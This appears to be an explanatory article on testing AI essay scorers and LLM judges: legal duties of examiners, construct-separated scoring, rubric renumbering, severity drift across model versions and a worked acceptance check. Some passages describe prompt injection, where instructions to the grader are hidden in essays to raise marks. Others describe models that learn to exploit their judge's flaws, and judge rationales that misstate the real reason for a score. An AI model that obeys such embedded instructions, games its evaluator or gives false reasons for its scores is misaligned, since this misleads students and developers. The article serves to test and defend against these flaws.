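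Candidates have more protection when an examiner marks a defensible answer as wrong. A court reviews in full whether the answer was defensible, and a solution argued consistently with weighty reasons must not count as wrong just because the examiner prefers another. An examiner also may not penalize the same error twice. If a law student wrongly decides early on that a contract is void, and the later steps follow correctly from that decision, the examiner may not deduct marks again just because those steps differ from the model answer. A program that compares each step with the model answer could easily make these repeat deductions, and its rationale for each one would sound correct.

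Examiners must give the essential reasons for a grade. If the candidate raises well-supported objections, the examiners must also reconsider the grade. No other body may do this for them, and giving written reasons does not replace it. Examiners must also read each script personally and evaluate it independently. Running the program again would therefore not count as reconsideration, even if it produced a new and more detailed rationale.

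This procedure depends on candidates knowing what to object to. One of the raters in Lumley's study took off a mark for "a couple of spelling errors" after feeling that the text was too short. A candidate given that reason might prove that one of the spellings was correct, and the rater could then find another pretext for the same mark. If the stated reason had been length, the candidate could have replied that the rubric contained no such criterion. A false reason can defeat an appeal even if the candidate had access to every step.

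Human examiners would find it hard to meet a legal duty to prove that every reason they give is the real one, and such a duty might encourage them to write as little as possible. Personal reconsideration is a reasonable alternative, because an examiner who rereads the script can change the grade for reasons nobody wrote down the first time. It works less well for programs, which cannot rethink a grade in that sense, but a company has less excuse than an examiner for giving a reason it has never tested.

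### An error that no average would reveal

In their study of the TCF, Wilkens and colleagues found a French essay with "è" typed for "e" on which the program failed. This happened in research, not in live scoring, but it could also happen to a real candidate. The example shows which of these protections might catch a mistake.

The published limits would not have caught the error. The study's main collection contained 27,683 essays, so a mistake of three levels on one essay would change the average score by only about 0.0001 levels. Comparisons between groups would also have missed it, because the registration records did not show its cause. The researchers found the essay by looking individually at cases where the program had gone badly wrong, which they could identify only because people had also scored the essays. If a program alone scores a live test, the company has human scores to check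 against only for the essays it sends to raters.

An explanation might have helped, depending on its form. "Frequent spelling errors lowered your score" could be faithful, because the program may well have treated the altered words as misspellings, but it would sound so ordinary that the candidate might accept it. A list of the words that lowered the score would show the same wrong accent repeatedly, and the candidate or an examiner would probably notice. A separate language model might ignore the accents and praise the essay. This would give the candidate a false account of the score, but praise alongside a low score could also raise suspicion.

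Once somebody notices such an error, the company has clearer duties. Under Standard 6.13, it should send a corrected report explaining the correction, as soon as practicable, to everyone who might use the wrong score for a decision. The ITC's guidelines on quality control advise deciding in advance how to handle mistakes found after scores are released. The company should also search its other essays for the same pattern of accents, because other candidates may have accepted the comment about spelling without complaining.

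## Putting an AI evaluator that explains itself into use

LLM judges now grade students, rank competing models' answers and supply training signals, the scores that another model learns to raise. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) expect AI systems to run increasingly in their own feedback loops. They consider an LLM judge the most practical source of feedback when there is no list of right answers. People also act on a judge's rationales, so a false rationale can mislead a model's developer as easily as a student.

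The tests used for essay scoring also work on any AI judge that applies written criteria to open-ended text, because a tester can still change one thing in a response and see how the score changes. The two cases are less alike in whose responses are scored. A testing company knows roughly who takes its test and can check its program on a sample of them, but a judge of model outputs will soon receive answers from models that nobody has built yet.

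A model trained on the judge's scores also adapts to the judge, like a candidate who retakes a test thousands of times and sees the score after each attempt. Nagl describes a small version of this from his earlier work with law examination questions. Prompts optimized against a strict judge fitted that judge's habits too closely, while prompts optimized against a lenient judge carried over better to other judges.

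Another difference is that a student who typed the wrong accent throughout an essay might eventually appeal the score, whereas no candidate will complain if an evaluator misjudges a model's answer. Developers therefore have to look for such errors themselves, for example by having people review a random sample of verdicts and the cases where two judges disagree most.

Harshness is a smaller problem when scoring model outputs than when scoring students. A judge that is equally harsh to every answer still ranks two models correctly, but it could fail a student.

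### One call or several

The cheapest design asks for a score for each criterion, an overall score and a rationale in a single call. Each score can then influence the next because they appear in one text, and the overall score may not equal the sum of the criterion scores. Nagl notes that language models make mistakes when adding and recommends using code to calculate the total and convert it to a grade.

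A developer can instead score each criterion in its own call. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports a test of this with six inexpensive judges and 125 essays. The test measured residual halo, the correlation that remains between criterion scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty. Separate calls reduced the median residual halo from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges showed a reduction.

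This test was exploratory, and lower halo does not prove that the separate scores were more accurate, since scoring each criterion at random would also remove the halo. Separate calls do not guarantee separate judgments either, because the scores can still all reflect the same general impression of the essay.

The evidence on agreement with human graders is less encouraging. Nagl summarizes a study of 205 answers from four US law school examinations, in which GPT-5's grades correlated between .78 and .93 with the professor's when it had the professor's rubric, and between .66 and .80 without it. Asking for a score on each element of the rubric did not improve agreement. Separate scores may still be useful because a tester can check them one at a time.

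Scoring each criterion separately can also lose rules that connect the criteria. In a Polish study that Nagl cites, an AI judge had the examination committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. A developer could code a rule that caps the total when there is a fundamental error, but somebody has to foresee the error, and nobody tested whether such a rule would have worked in this case.

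### How Duolingo confines a model's influence

The Duolingo English Test uses a stricter form of separation. Huang and colleagues describe it using a 2026 report by Nitin Madnani, Phoebe Mulcaire and Danwei Cai, who warn that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". The test divides writing ability into parts and measures each part with its own features. Some features come from language models, but a model's rating can affect the score only through the part it belongs to, so Duolingo can measure how much each part contributed.

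The test's technical manual, from Duolingo (2025), lists the parts with an example of a feature for each.

| Part of the construct | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Similarity in meaning between the question and the response |
| Discourse coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | Share of words at an advanced level |
| Grammar | How deeply phrases are nested in the sentences |
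| Fluency (speaking only) | Words per second |
| Pronunciation (speaking only) | The speech recognizer's confidence in its transcript |

Suppose that a writing score is the average of four equally weighted parts, and that one of them, coherence, consists only of the language model's rating. If that rating is two points too high, the total rises by half a point, and a tester can find the excess under "coherence". In a system that goes straight from essay to score, the same misjudgment could raise the total by any amount, and nothing in the output would show it.

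The design controls where a rating enters the score, but not what determines the rating. If grammar errors led experts to rate coherence lower (a halo effect), a model trained on their ratings may do the same. Duolingo could check this by adding grammar errors to essays and seeing whether the coherence rating falls. Rating the parts of an essay separately may also miss qualities that depend on several parts together, such as the persuasiveness of an argument that relies on its exact wording.

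The manual claims more for the scorers than its evidence supports. Automated scores correlated with human ratings at .84 for speaking and .85 for writing, close to the .85 and .87 between human ratings. Duolingo concludes from this similarity that the scorers are "attending to and equally weighting the same subconstructs" as the raters. But the length scorer and the error scorer in the earlier example agreed perfectly without sharing a feature. Removing one part at a time and measuring the effect on scores would be better evidence, and the design makes that easy.

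Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers, 2026* (2026) says that the AI agreed with humans "about 85% of the time". This looks like the manual's correlations restated as a percentage, which changes their meaning. A program that scored every response a full level too low could correlate .85 with the raters without ever giving the same score.

The guide is more careful elsewhere, explaining that the AI doesn't judge as a rater does and that its features are clues to ability. It also prints 18 real answers and explains each score using the scoring criteria. Duolingo could check these explanations against the measured contribution of each part.

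### Whether the verdict follows the criteria

Some judges give an overall verdict of their own alongside the criterion scores. Feuer and colleagues check how far one follows from the other by running a regression that predicts the verdict from the criterion scores. Their regression allows for curves and for combinations of criteria. With squares and products it would look like this:

$$\text{verdict} \approx b_0 + \sum_k b_k c_k + \sum_{k \le l} b_{kl}\, c_k c_l$$

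Here $c_k$ is the score for criterion $k$, and the regression finds the values of $b$ that fit best. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in verdicts that the criterion scores account for. Feuer and colleagues convert it into a measure of the part left over:

$$S = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

If $R^2$ is .75, $S$ is .50, so the typical unexplained part of a verdict is half a standard deviation. If $R^2$ is only .10, $S$ is .95, and the criterion scores barely predict the verdict, so a rationale built from them would explain it poorly.

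A low $R^2$ has several possible causes. The judge's verdicts may depend on something outside the rubric, or they may vary from run to run. To separate these, a tester can average the verdicts and the criterion scores over several runs and refit the regression. If $R^2$ stays low, random variation is probably not the main cause.

$R^2$ can be high even when the criterion scores are unsound. A judge that forms one impression and reports it as the score for every criterion will have an $R^2$ close to 1, and so will a judge that picks the verdict first and fills in scores to match. The regression also needs many responses. With five criteria, it has 20 terms besides the constant, and on 40 responses it would reach an average $R^2$ of 20/39, or .51, even if the verdicts were random. The tester should therefore measure $R^2$ on responses that were not used to fit the regression.

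When code calculates the total from the criterion scores, this check becomes unnecessary, and the tester can concentrate on the criterion scores themselves.

Feuer and colleagues propose a different remedy for bias in general, which is to pull a judge's scores towards the middle and add a calculated amount of random noise. A measured bias will then rarely move the results by more than a set amount. In their tests with four judges, the adjusted scores correlated at .61 to .99 with the original rankings. This might suit a leaderboard, but no rationale can explain the part of a score that comes from random noise.

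### Renumbering the rubric

A judge's score should depend on the descriptions in the rubric and not on the numbers attached to them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether it does by reversing the numbers and keeping the descriptions the same, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". They converted each reversed score back by subtracting it from 6. A judge that follows the descriptions would give an excellent answer a 5 on the normal scale and a 1 on the reversed one, which converts back to 5.

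Judges also disagree with themselves when nothing changes, so the researchers ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

$A_{\text{same}}$ is the share of responses that got the same score on both normal runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that got the same score from the normal and the reversed rubric. On a collection of news summaries, reversing the rubric lowered Gemma-4-31B's agreement by 17 percentage points, from 98% to about 81%, and GPT-5.4's by only 4, from 86% to about 82%. The two models look equally robust if only $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is compared.

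Across seven judges and five collections, $\Delta$ was above .02 in 30 of the 35 combinations. Larger models did not always show a smaller effect, as the bigger of two Qwen models did worse than the smaller one on four collections. For six of the seven judges, the effect on the summaries was largest for coherence or relevance and smallest for consistency with the source text. If essays follow the same pattern, the effect may be larger on scores for organization than on scores for factual accuracy.

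These results show that the way a scale is numbered affects the scores, but they don't show that scores on the normal scale are wrong. A reversed scale is unusual, so some judges may make mistakes with it, as a person would. A tester could replace the numbers with letters to see whether the disagreement shrinks.

Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each response in both directions and averaging the two scores. This raised agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though only by .003 to .040. It also requires twice as many scoring runs and leaves two rationales for one score. If one direction gives a 4 and the other converts to a 2, the reported score is 3, which neither rationale explains.

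### Watching for changes in severity

A judge can pass every test and then change when the company hosting it replaces the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports an August 2026 audit of 12 judges from four providers, covering 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Each judge scored its essays three times.

The largest differences were in severity, or how high or low a judge scores in general. On 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination scored from 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, a spread of 219 points. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too high or too low, but such an error would not affect the spread.

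All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, from .47 to .56. Correlation doesn't measure how severely a judge scores, because subtracting 200 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. On the English essays, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, and the spread among the judges was 15% to 33%.

Severity matters most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but were failed by Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Correcting its average with 100 human-scored essays reduced these false failures to 10% but produced 16% false passes. About a quarter of the results still disagreed with the human scores, so the corrected judge was not fit to decide alone.

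All five switches from an older model to a newer one changed the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The shifts followed no predictable pattern. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms could have seen its students' scores fall by 133 points even if their writing had not changed. The models' rationales would probably have attributed the drop to the essays. One model also became unavailable partway through the study.

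A small fixed set of essays can catch most such changes. The tester has the old and new versions score the same essays, then compares the average difference with its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of essays. If that standard deviation is 50 points, 20 essays give a standard error of 11, so a shift of 19 points could easily be due to chance. With 100 essays the standard error is 5, and the same shift is unlikely to be due to chance. In the audit, 20 essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four of the five changes, and the smallest change needed about 100.

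Rewording the rubric can also change how the judges rank from lenient to harsh. A paraphrase changed the ranking considerably in English but left it mostly intact in Portuguese.

The audit found no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters. An initial comparison across different tests had suggested they might, but when the judges and two raters scored the same traits on the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the rater with the stronger halo. The author added this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The judges gave scores without rationales, so the audit cannot show whether changing the model also changes the reasons for a score.

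### Safeguards and suitable uses

Nagl proposes seven safeguards for a judge that applies a rubric to law examinations.

| Safeguard | What it involves |
|---|---|
| **A rubric for the task** | An examiner writes or reviews criteria that give credit for arguments and allow for alternative solutions |
| **Checked evidence** | The judge quotes a passage for each credit, and code confirms that the answer contains it |
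| **Probes before use** | Blank, padded and manipulated answers must receive the scores that the tester fixed in advance |
| **Repeated runs** | Differences between runs, judges and rubric versions must be small compared with differences between answers |
| **Calibration** | People grade a sample independently, and a separate sample serves for the final test |
| **An examiner who decides** | The examiner reads every answer, and the judge only proposes a grade and flags doubtful cases |
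| **Records and data protection** | The system records the rubric, model version, prompts, quotations and every human change, and handles scripts lawfully |

Code can confirm that a quoted passage exists, but not that the judge's interpretation of it is right or that it deserves the points. Only a deletion test would reveal whether the passage influenced the score. The probes come closer to testing the reasons. Nagl wants testers to remove a decisive argument from an answer and confirm that its credit disappears, and to add an instruction addressed to the judge and confirm that nothing changes. In one study Nagl cites, such hidden instructions succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on rubric-based graders.

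Each safeguard has some evidence behind it, but nobody has tested them together. Using them together may also save less work than a school expects. In a study of a calculus examination, people had to mark about 70% of the items for the results to be as accurate as human marking.

Nagl thinks the evidence is strongest for feedback on practice examinations and for comparing legal AI models against experts' rubrics, although nobody has shown that feedback written by a model improves learning in law. Using an AI judge as a second reader is plausible but barely tested. On the US law examinations, a review of the largest disagreements between the professor and the model found errors by both. Nagl found no study that validates an AI judge for grading examinations for credit without an examiner, and legal duties are also an obstacle.

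Nagl's list does not include training signals, and using an evaluator as one requires more caution than using it for a benchmark. A flaw in the evaluator that affects one answer in a hundred hardly changes a ranking, but a model trained on the evaluator's scores can learn to produce that kind of answer every time.

### A worked acceptance check

The AI judge in this example and its results are invented. A group of schools wants to use it for practice essays. The judge scores argument, evidence, organization and language from 1 to 5, using a separate call for each, and gives a one-sentence reason with a quotation. Code averages the four scores.

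The tester needs 300 typical essays that two raters have marked independently on every criterion, 100 to correct the judge's severity and 200 for the final comparison. An editor makes the altered copies from another 60 essays. Two people who don't know which change the editor intended must identify it in each copy, and the tester discards any copy they can't agree on. The tester also writes down the limits before running anything.

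The basic checks come first, because a judge that fails them isn't worth testing further.

| Test | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same criterion score on a second run | At least 90% | 94% |
| Agreement with a rater (QWK); the two raters reach .78 | At least .70 | .74 |
| Average gap from the raters after correction | At most 0.10 points | 0.04 |
| Extra disagreement after renumbering the rubric | At most .05 | .11 for organization, .03 or less for the others |
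| Rise in the total after repeating a paragraph | At most 0.05 points | 0.02 |
| Essays whose total rises after an added instruction to give top marks | None of 60 | 4 of 60 |

The developer adds a filter for embedded instructions, then tests it on 60 essays with newly worded instructions. No scores rise, but the true rate at which such instructions succeed could still be as high as 5%, so the developer should keep looking for attacks. The tester also plants cues such as a student's name or language status. These don't change the scores, because the program deletes those details before it calls the judge.

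Next, the tester makes the essays worse in one respect at a time. The table shows the average change in each score.

| Change to the essay | Argument | Evidence | Organization | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reasoning | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Irrelevant examples of equal length | −0.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled paragraphs | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| More language errors | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

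The organization score hardly changes when the paragraphs are reordered, but it falls sharply when the language gets worse, so "weak organization" would be a false reason for most students. If the developer hid the reason but kept the score, students would still lose points for language errors under organization, which accounts for 0.15 of the 0.4 points that these errors take off the total. The developer therefore removes organization from the total, repeats the comparison with the raters' marks on the other three criteria, and leaves organization to the teachers.

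The last test checks the reasons that students will read. For each criterion, an editor fixes the fault given as the reason for the score in one copy of each of 60 essays. In a second copy, the editor changes a similar amount of text elsewhere.

| What the editor repairs | Criterion score rises | Rises after the change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The named fault in the argument | 44 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
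| The named fault in the evidence | 47 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| The one language error quoted | 6 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| All language errors of that kind | 41 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The reasons for argument and evidence pass. The quoted language error is real, but correcting it alone makes no more difference than a change elsewhere, so it can serve only as an example of a wider problem. For an essay with scores of 4, 2 and 3, the report could read:

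- "Evidence: 2 out of 5. Your second example does not support your claim, which probably lowered this score."
- "Language: 3 out of 5. Frequent verb errors, such as 'he go', probably lowered this score."
- "Of the three scores, evidence lowered your average the most."
- "The program does not score organization. Ask your teacher about it."

Only the first two statements need "probably", because repairing the fault failed to raise the score in about a quarter or more of the essays. The third follows from the arithmetic. If a student needs a firmer answer, the school can have someone repair the fault in that student's essay and run the program again.

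This wording is valid only for the model and rubric the tester checked. The schools should keep 100 essays for comparing versions and rerun the altered copies whenever the model or the rubric changes, because a new version could give the same average scores for different reasons. Until the new version passes, they can publish its scores without reasons.

A developer who uses a judge to train a model would repeat the same tests on new answers at each stage of training, because earlier answers would not contain the tricks the model has learned since.
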